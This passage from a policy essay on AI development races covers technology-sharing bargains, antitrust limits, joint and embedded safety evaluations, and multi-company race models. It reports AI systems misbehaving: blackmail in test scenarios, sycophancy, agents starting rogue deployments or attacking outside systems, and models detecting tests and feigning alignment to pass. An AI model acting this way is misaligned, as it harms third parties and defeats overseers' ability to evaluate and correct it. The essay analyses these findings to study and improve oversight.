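Payments are sometimes better than sharing technology. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only payments work, and a laggard that has fallen far behind is less likely to rejoin the race after an unexpected event. They mention a third option, in which the leader lets the laggard use its systems without revealing how they work, as AI companies do when they sell access over the internet. This has the same weakness as cash, because the laggard's own knowledge doesn't grow and the leader could cut off access once the laggard could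 no longer compete.

### How the bargain survives cheating

The basic model assumes that each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption for one side at a time.

In the first case, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving technology from the leader. It cannot profit from its secret discoveries until it uses them openly, and a failure would reveal what it was doing. For some parameter values, the laggard would cheat, so the leader refuses to share. For others, secret research is not worthwhile, particularly if the breakthrough is probably far away or failures are frequent or harmful. Even without the threat of exposure, a laggard may choose not to cheat, because it receives the leader's older discoveries for free instead of paying to make its own.

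In the second case, the laggard cannot see when the leader makes a discovery, so the leader could hide its progress. Instead, the two can agree that the leader will hand over one discovery at regular intervals. This works for some parameter values, but the agreement can collapse by accident. If the leader has a long run of bad luck and the laggard catches up, the leader has nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

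These results show that a bargain does not always need perfect inspection, but not that it could survive if neither side could observe the other. The states would also have to agree on what counts as one discovery. The paper suggests that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

A more serious omission is that states in this model cannot choose how careful to be. Technology from the leader carries no risk for the laggard, so there is no risk compensation. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, technology could turn a hopeless laggard into a capable and frustrated one. Stafford and colleagues suggest that outsiders might make a dangerous race safer by helping the laggard draw level, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Helping a hopeless laggard only part of the way could make the race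 more dangerous. The promise to stop research would not prevent this if the laggard could still recklessly deploy the technology it had received, so a bargain would also need rules about deployment.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968, is the real agreement closest to the model. It offered countries civilian nuclear technology in exchange for a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

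By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should prohibit the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that did not already have it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. In 1958, American intelligence had judged several of them capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967. The final version requires that inspections not hamper peaceful nuclear development, and it commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of civilian nuclear technology.

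Stafford and Trager see this as an example of a gap that was neither too small nor too large. Some countries were close enough to having a bomb that the superpowers made concessions, but most of those countries were still far enough away to accept the deal. In 1963, President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear powers within a decade. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them.

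The treaty is weaker evidence for the model than this comparison suggests. Nuclear weapons already existed, so nobody was competing to invent them. Many countries also had other reasons not to build them, such as the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. And according to the historian Dane Swango, whose objection Stafford and Trager discuss, the United States was not committed, when it ratified the treaty, to helping countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and it was willing to share technology with some countries that stayed outside the treaty.

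The more serious criticism is that civilian aid spread the technology it was supposed to contain. Much of the knowledge needed for nuclear power is also useful for a weapons program, and studies cited in *The IAEA Solution* found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate over whether the arrangement has done more harm than good.

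One of the studies also found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons program. Neither finding establishes causation, because a government that already wanted a bomb had a reason to seek civilian nuclear help and more reason to refuse to sign the treaty. The conditions attached to the aid may have mattered most. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers made assistance conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements, and the prospect of that assistance persuaded some countries to join.

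Nuclear rivals have also shared safety methods. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War (Ding, 2024, *Keep your enemies safer*). Both had already deployed their weapons, so better safeguards could not have led either to deploy them for the first time. Safeguards might still have encouraged them to keep more weapons on high alert, which would be a milder form of risk compensation.

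### What AI companies can share

AI companies already share some of their safety work. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, a critical commentary, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share testing protocols. Anthropic also runs a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members share sensitive technical information and best practices. They use a version of Anthropic's Mythos model that is not available to the public to find security weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This lets Anthropic share a powerful model for defense without revealing how it works.

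The same commentary mentions that Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI and has rights to its intellectual property until 2032. Companies can therefore transfer advanced AI technology by contract, at least when the recipient is an investor. But the bargain that Stafford and Trager describe depends on the recipient agreeing to stop developing its own models, and none of these arrangements requires that.

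Competition law makes that part especially difficult. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, a joint commitment to slow development could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The law that gives some protection to joint research would cover such a commitment only in part. A deal in which the leader rewarded the trailing developer for leaving the race would probably be even harder to defend, because it would remove a competitor from the market altogether.

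Companies face this risk even without a formal agreement. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver. The lawsuit does not prove that an agreement existed, but it gives companies a reason to be careful about what they discuss.

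Sharing safety methods carries less legal risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which American competition agencies explained that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. The statement is a useful model for sharing information about weaknesses and defenses, but it does not necessarily cover agreements about capabilities, the pace of development or release dates. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and has offered to meet any leading laboratory with a concern. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies.

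Clearer rules would still help. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) shows that the agencies were still working on new ones in July 2026. Mills's *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. The bill would make it easier to share safety methods, but not to exchange technology in return for restraint.

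A broader exemption has met strong resistance. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The objection is especially strong here because the bargain in the model guarantees that the leader wins. Two states might accept that outcome to avoid a catastrophe, but a competition authority also has to consider customers and the companies left out of the deal.

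### Whether the bargain would be worth keeping

Even if the law allowed the bargain, a laggard would accept it only if the leader offered something the laggard could not get more easily elsewhere. A laggard that can copy the leader's methods from published papers, hire the leader's engineers or steal its files has little reason to give up its own research for older discoveries that would soon reach it anyway. In Gan's model, methods spreading from the leader supplied most of the follower's early progress. The leader could offer newer discoveries, but that would narrow the gap and might make the laggard want to race again. Better security at the leading companies would make theft harder and a bargain more feasible.

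The laggard must also be able to carry out its threat to resume racing, because that threat keeps the leader sharing. In the model, a state that has done no research for years can start again at full speed, but a company that stopped developing advanced models would probably lose its best researchers and some of its investors. After a year or two, the leader might see no danger in breaking its promise, and the bargain would fail in the same way as one based on cash. The laggard might prevent this by continuing research that the agreement allowed in a related area, as countries without nuclear weapons can do with civilian nuclear research.

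Sharing only safety methods avoids most of these problems, but the line between safety and capability is unclear. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can prevent accidents and make the model more useful to customers. A trailing developer that received such a technique, or the method of rewriting safety examples in a model's own style, would have a safer and better product.

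The leader then has to weigh the lower risk against the stronger competition. In the example at an enmity of 0.6, halving the risk of the laggard's shortcut was worth 0.06 to the leader. If the same method also raised the laggard's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, the leader would lose more than it gained and would do better to keep the method to itself, although sharing it would still halve the chance of a disaster for everyone else.

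## Joint testing and outside evaluators

A leading company that keeps its safety methods private can still help test a rival's system, or both companies can admit the same outside evaluator. Such joint testing could change a trailing developer's choice by correcting a mistaken estimate of how dangerous a shortcut is, or by spreading the cost of testing and so lowering the safety tax. It could also supply the evidence needed for a verifiable standard and show each company that its rival is tested too.

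None of the race models by Armstrong, Stafford, Emery-Xu and their colleagues, by Fudenberg and Koh, or by Gan includes a joint test. These four effects are therefore inferences from what the models imply about danger, cost, detection and trust.

### Learning how dangerous a shortcut is

The company four months behind may not know how dangerous skipping its six weeks of tests would be. Suppose skipping them would carry a risk of disaster of either 5 or 25 percent, and the company considers the two equally likely. As before, skipping the tests raises its chance of winning from 10 to 30 percent, and running them leaves a 2 percent risk. A short joint evaluation would reveal which risk the company faces before it decides. This example is invented for illustration.

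Without the evaluation, the company has to go by the average risk, 15 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, skipping the tests brings a gain of $0.5\times0.20=0.10$ and a loss of $0.5\times0.13=0.065$, so the company skips them. If the evaluation shows that the risk is 25 percent, the loss rises to $0.5\times0.23=0.115$ and the company runs the tests, which lower the risk to 2 percent. If the evaluation shows that the risk is 5 percent, the company still skips them. The expected risk with the evaluation is therefore 3.5 percent, the average of 2 and 5 percent, which is less than a quarter of the 15 percent without it.

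At an enmity of 0.3, the same evaluation increases the danger. The gain from skipping the tests is 0.06 and the average loss is $0.7\times0.13=0.091$, so a company that knows only the average runs the tests, and the risk is 2 percent. If the company learns that the risk without the tests is only 5 percent, the loss falls to 0.021 and it skips them. If it learns that the risk is 25 percent, it still runs them. The expected risk therefore rises from 2 percent to 3.5 percent.

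| Laggard's enmity | Without the evaluation | With the evaluation | Expected risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | Runs its tests | Runs its tests | Stays at 2% |
| 0.13 to 0.39 | Runs its tests | Skips them if the risk is 5% | Rises from 2% to 3.5% |
| 0.39 to 0.53 | Skips its tests | Runs them if the risk is 25% | Falls from 15% to 3.5% |
| Above 0.53 | Skips its tests | Skips its tests | Stays at 15% |

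Whether the evaluation helps depends on what the laggard would have done without it. The pattern resembles risk compensation, although the evaluation changes only what the company knows and leaves the technology as dangerous as before. With these numbers, the evaluation can do much more good than harm, because it lowers the risk by 11.5 points in one range and raises it by 1.5 in the other.

The company might also be wrong about the average risk. If its engineers were convinced the risk was 5 percent, it would skip its tests at an enmity of 0.3 as well as 0.5, and the evaluation would cut the expected risk from 15 to 3.5 percent in both cases. If they were convinced the risk was 25 percent, it would run the tests at both levels, and the evaluation could only make it less careful. Overconfidence is probably the more common mistake among companies tempted to hurry, since companies that believe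 the risk is high have less reason to hurry.

The two companies value the evaluation very differently. At an enmity of 0.5, it raises the laggard's expected payoff by only 0.0075, so the laggard would hardly accept a week's delay for it. A leader with the same enmity gains 0.165 because it faces fewer disasters and loses the race less often, so it has good reason to pay for the test. At an enmity of 0.3, the laggard gains 0.02 and the leader loses 0.045, so the leader might reasonably refuse to help.

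### Cost, evidence and assurance

Sharing the cost of tests can change the laggard's choice even if the laggard learns nothing new. Suppose cheaper testing raised a careful laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 20 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, the gain from skipping the tests would fall to 0.05, less than the average loss of 0.065, so the laggard would run them.

Companies can divide the work of designing tests and building simulated environments, but each still has to run the tests on its own model and is delayed for as long as that takes. Joint testing also requires contracts and security checks that a company testing alone doesn't need.

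If compliance with a standard can be verified, a good outside tester makes it easier to catch companies that cheat without accusing honest ones. A rival company knows the technology well, but it would benefit if a competitor had to postpone a release, so it might exaggerate the faults it finds. Two companies that test each other might instead agree to be lenient. An independent body has no reason to do either, provided it doesn't depend on the companies for income or access.

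Testing can reassure a trailing developer only if the leader is tested too. A trailing developer that sees the leader go through the same evaluation has less reason to fear that its own delay will only widen the gap. But if the published results show that the two companies are close, both may cut back on precautions, as they do in some of the models in which capabilities are revealed.

### Two rivals test each other's models

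In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, in what OpenAI (2025) called a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation". Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested four publicly available OpenAI models and compared them with two of Anthropic's, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safety filters so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

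An AI agent based on Claude did much of the work, playing users in thousands of simulated conversations that grew out of 250 starting prompts. Another Claude model scored the results, usually without being told which model it was judging. In a separate set of scenarios designed to elicit harmful behavior, OpenAI's o3 used blackmail in 9 percent of trials and o4-mini in 1 percent. Bowman and colleagues had to alter the scenarios for these two models, so the figures are not comparable with those for the others.

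They found no model from either company that was egregiously misaligned, meaning badly at odds with what its developers intended. Overall, o3 and o4-mini did as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, such as those for bomb recipes. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

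OpenAI's results for Claude were also mixed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, the Claude 4 models were generally good at prioritizing the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but worse at resisting attempts to bypass the safeguards they had learned in training. They did especially well on some tests of scheming and especially badly on others.

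Anthropic published results in which a competitor's models matched or beat its own, which is some evidence that rivals can test each other fairly. The stakes were low, however, because the models were already on sale. An unfavorable finding could embarrass a company but could not delay a launch. The exercise did not include OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, which was not yet available.

Bowman and colleagues report that OpenAI's findings taught them about limitations in their own models, so the exercise corrected some estimates of danger. It seems to have done less to reduce the effort of testing. They expect such close coordination to remain a small part of their safety testing because it takes a lot of organizing and expertise in unfamiliar models. Their software was designed for Claude, which probably caused most of the errors that OpenAI's models made when using tools. These errors appeared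 in about 6 percent of transcripts for GPT-4o and o3. The software could not test o3-pro at all. Bowman and colleagues think openly releasing test materials is more scalable, and have released some of their own. If they are right, rivals can get most of the savings in effort by sharing tests, without running them together.

### Governments work on common methods

Government institutes have also tested models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The members wanted a better, shared way to test models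 across many languages.

A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and the European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

Joint work on testing methods can make a safety standard easier to enforce. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Korean. One institute might pass the model and another fail it, and the developer could then dispute any penalty. Agreed methods would prevent some of these disputes and make a certificate from one country more convincing to a company in another.

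A trailing developer can learn little about its rivals from the exercises, because they were meant to improve testing rather than to decide whether a particular company could release a system. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* also lists neither the United States nor China as a participant.

### One evaluator inside four companies

In early 2026, METR arranged something closer to mutual assurance for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. The companies also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI agents in their own work.

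METR examined whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It asked what the agents were capable of, whether they might try to start one, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth. METR concluded that they could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

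Four competitors submitted to the same evaluator during the same four weeks, and the evaluation covered systems not yet on sale. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This reduces the danger of showing rivals how close they are, but a trailing company could not learn from the report whether the leader is as careful as it is.

Any company could also have left the pilot without the public knowing, as long as it did so before approving the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company began the process and withdrew. Companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave, so allowing unannounced exits could make the industry look safer than it is. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account, and planned to repeat it in late 2026.

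### Embedded evaluators since September

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, with its computers and its staff. Anthropic promised in September to admit them, and Altman later made the same promise, describing it as "employee-like access".

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and on October 15 it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. METR is at the highest level, where publication rights are similar to the second level's and evaluators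 have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or ask it to leave.

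OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines OpenAI's plans with the terms the evaluators have made public.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
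| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

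This is well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

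The scope of the assessments may matter more than the evaluators' access. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They could still correct OpenAI's estimate of how dangerous its models are. But a rival that wants to know whether OpenAI ran its planned tests before a release would learn little from them, as would an inspector enforcing a standard.

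### What a deep assessment can tell rivals

The most detailed outside assessment so far examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR spent 11 weeks on it, with access to unreleased models' test scores and interviews with researchers. The assessment began before the September pledge and is separate from the embedded program, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

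This was the source of the finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they had before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. These figures measure different things, and both could be accurate. But a company that judged its overall speed by its employees' impressions could be badly wrong, and an outside evaluator can help correct that mistake.

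Other developers can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which McCandlish argued would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable argument in a race, but the redactions mean that rivals have to take METR's word for the conclusions. An evaluation redacted this way can reassure only companies that trust the evaluator.

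The unredacted conclusion also tells trailing companies how fast the leader is moving, which may itself change how much risk they take.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. The article also mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties. An evaluator that could lose a large contract has a reason to be lenient, however good its staff are.

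Refusing payment only partly solves this problem. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI for its pilot, but both still depend on the companies for access. METR explains in its pilot report that the need for good working relationships influenced the option to leave silently and its high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

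Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. People other than OpenAI's executives will therefore have the full evidence, but they still belong to the same organization. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the evaluators see.

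In the earlier calculation, at an enmity of 0.5, a rival gained about 20 times as much from the laggard's evaluation as the laggard did, so rivals might help pay for it. The public would gain from it too. Companies could contribute to a common fund, or a government could charge them a fee, with a separate body assigning the evaluators so that no company pays directly for its own evaluation.

### Time and access

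A trailing developer decides whether to cut corners before it releases a system, so an evaluation of released models, such as the 2025 exchange, comes too late to affect that decision. Transluce will be able to study at least one internal model, but OpenAI's rivals will not learn what it finds, because the agreement lets it publish findings only about released models.

Evaluations before release are often brief. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days in September with the kind of remote access customers have, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Waiting two weeks for outside evaluators would add a third to the company's six weeks of tests, but the evaluation could add no time if they worked during those six weeks.

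More time does not help evaluators much if they have too much to read. Mother Jones reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. They had so much material that they left most of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'.

Evaluating more powerful systems also requires better containment. During some tests in 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems and harmed outside organizations.

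### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic requires outside evaluators to be able to notice when a test has failed for this reason, for example when a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

Such failures can make an evaluation worse than none. In the example with a risk of 5 or 25 percent, suppose that half of the dangerous systems detect that they are being evaluated, behave well and pass as safe. At an enmity of 0.5, the expected risk is then about 9 percent, compared with 3.5 percent with a reliable evaluation and 15 percent with none. At an enmity of 0.3, a company that trusts the result skips its tests whenever its system passes, and the risk rises from 2 to about 9 percent.

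A company that knew how often dangerous systems passed would put the risk after a pass at about 12 percent. For a company with an enmity of 0.3, that is slightly too high to skip its tests, so it would run them. Evaluators should therefore report how likely they are to miss a dangerous system as well as whether they found a problem. That likelihood is hard to estimate because their records don't include the dangerous systems they missed.

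Reading a model's chain of thought can help evaluators, since the model may write there that it suspects a test. In 2025, Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that depended on this private text. METR had access to it in its 2026 pilot, and Transluce will have it at OpenAI. This is an improvement, but a model might also recognize a test without writing anything about it. Records of how agents behaved in ordinary work are therefore useful. Apollo plans to examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use, where they have less reason to suspect an evaluation.

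### When a bad result changes nothing

METR has publicly criticized Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) judged that the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

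An outside opinion is especially valuable here because a company has an incentive not to declare the threshold crossed. But METR could only publish its view, not make Anthropic act on it, and a company less concerned about its reputation for safety could have ignored the review.

Information alone also doesn't stop the most hostile rivals from skipping tests. In the example, a laggard with an enmity above 0.53 skips its tests even when it knows that the risk is 25 percent. At an enmity of 0.6, it gains 0.028 by skipping them. A penalty of 0.03, or 5 percent of its loss if it lost the race, would be enough to stop it if every failed evaluation were penalized. The expected risk would then fall from 15 to 3.5 percent.

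Without the evaluation, deterring the same company would take a penalty of 0.068, more than twice the penalty needed with it, because the company would weigh an average risk of 15 percent instead of a known risk of 25 percent. In either case, the penalty could be a blocked release, which Amodei proposes giving licensed testers the power to impose.

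## From two players to several competing AI companies

Most of the models so far have two players, but each leading AI company has several rivals, which carry on when a blocked release slows it down. Adding players raises the total danger and changes how much each developer expects to lose by waiting.

### What changes with six developers

Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, whatever the others do. With two developers, the total risk is $1-0.95^2$, or 9.75 percent. With six, it is $1-0.95^6$, or 26.5 percent. If one of two developers made its system completely safe, the total risk would fall by 4.75 points. If one of six did so, it would fall by about 3.9 points, slightly less because another developer is more likely to cause a disaster anyway. A company's own precautions therefore still matter when it has five careless rivals.

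This contribution is the term $D-d$ in the earlier condition for cutting corners, and it hardly changes. The chance of winning by waiting changes much more. If six evenly matched developers all wait for a safe version, each wins one time in six, compared with one time in two when there are two developers. Each therefore loses $5e/6$ on average by waiting, rather than $e/2$.

Suppose a developer could instead release early, with a 15 percent chance of winning outright, a 5 percent chance of a disaster and an 80 percent chance that nothing happens. Early release ends the race 20 percent of the time, so it avoids a fifth of the expected loss from waiting. With one rival, it is worthwhile when $0.20\times e/2>0.05$, or when enmity is above 0.5. With five rivals, the threshold falls to 0.3. Making early release a fifth less risky, which is about how much a developer's own contribution shrank in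 the first example, would lower the threshold with one rival only to about 0.4.

These figures extend Stafford and colleagues' reasoning about a tie and are not in their paper, which makes the same point in words. Two evenly matched powers may hold back because each can hope to be first to a technology that is both safe and effective, and this hope fades as competitors join. The effect depends on there being a single winner. If six companies could all do well from the technology, each would lose much less by waiting.

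### More teams and smaller leads

Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for any number of teams. The table shows their results for an enmity of 0.5. As before, a higher maximum capability $\mu$ means skill matters more and skipping precautions matters less.

| $\mu$ | Two teams, private information | Five teams, private information | Two teams, public information | Five teams, public information |
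|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 72% | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 19% | 44% | 23% | 45% |
| 5 | 3% | 1% | 10% | 22% |

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety still depends only on its lead over the second-place team. Extra teams add danger only because they tend to narrow that lead. The average lead is a third of $\mu$ with two teams and a sixth of $\mu$ with five.

Private information can reverse the result, as the last row shows. When capabilities are private, only a winner with low capability takes large risks, and the best of five teams seldom has low capability. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two when $\mu$ is above about 3.8. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, because splitting them would help only in unusual conditions.

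A third player also creates a new kind of gap. In numerical examples, Stafford and colleagues compare races with one leader and two laggards, two leaders and one laggard, and a three-way tie. One leader and two laggards is the safest arrangement when enmity or low-tech performance is relatively low, because the laggards don't gamble. The tie is safest when both are high. At intermediate levels, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either alternative. In that case, helping one of two laggards catch up could make the race safer, but helping the other as well could make it more dangerous again.

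### The same resources in more hands

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams don't have to pay for their research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed. Artificial general intelligence then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

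The number of firms also affects whether extra resources are dangerous. More resources per firm always bring the technology sooner, but they raise the risk of catastrophe only when the number of firms is above a critical level. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can make firms safer when there are few of them, because each can do more safety work as well as move faster. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Competition authorities would find that hard to accept, since customers usually benefit from having more suppliers.

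Dziuda explains that firms above the critical size race at an expected loss because a firm that drops out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. The economists also conclude that if one firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. This matters for any company thinking of acting alone, but a second model with several companies gives the claim only qualified support.

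### Three companies in a takeoff

Gan, who modeled the two-country agreement described earlier, models three AI companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The companies go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Another 5 percent always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

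The three companies compete for a commercial prize worth as much as everything else they have at stake. Each month of lead raises a company's odds against a rival by about 8 percent, so a company one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time. A catastrophe at any one company destroys all three.

Gan takes the starting figures from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, with half of all computing power going to research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75 percent of the time. Gan then works out how strongly the market must reward a head start for three companies to choose that speed. The table compares this race with others, and with a rule that sets the same research share for every company, chosen to maximize their joint payoff.

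| Situation | Computing power used for research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three companies, no reward for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Even at 0.06 percent, the takeoff ends within six years, because computing power keeps doubling every six months and a slow company has far more of it by the time it reaches each stage. The common rule is based only on what the companies have at stake. It leaves out the benefit to customers from better systems and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

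### What makes a company refuse to wait

Delay is useful in this model because safety knowledge keeps growing. Gan calculates how much one more month would have to reduce the hazard before a racing company accepted it. In an equilibrium where all companies choose the same share, the required reduction is

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of companies, $r$ the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ the reward for a head start and $\pi$ the prize's share of the industry's total value. For three companies it is about 8.3 percent a month, and it has three parts:

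- 0.25 percent because a company wants its profits sooner
- 0.50 percent because a company that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three could remove together
- 7.5 percent because a month's delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

Companies acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percent, since the prize goes to one of them in any case.

Removing the contest for the prize first closes 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule. If each company instead first took full account of the hazard its own research adds, the risk would fall to 33 percent with the contest still in place, and the contest would then explain only 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65 percent. The contest and the companies' failure to take full account of that hazard multiply each other's effects, so a policy that weakens either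 one could do a lot of good.

These shares depend heavily on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. Below about 12 percent, companies would put more than half their computing power into research even with no contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, but those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous. The model can't predict how fast companies will race, because Gan chose a speed and set the reward for a head start to produce it. It can only show what kind of market would make that speed rational.

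The effect of extra companies also depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total hazard at any given research share stays the same however many companies there are. If each company instead adds its own hazard, as in the example with six developers, research shares can fall as companies join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one company to five.

### Whether rivals follow a company that slows down

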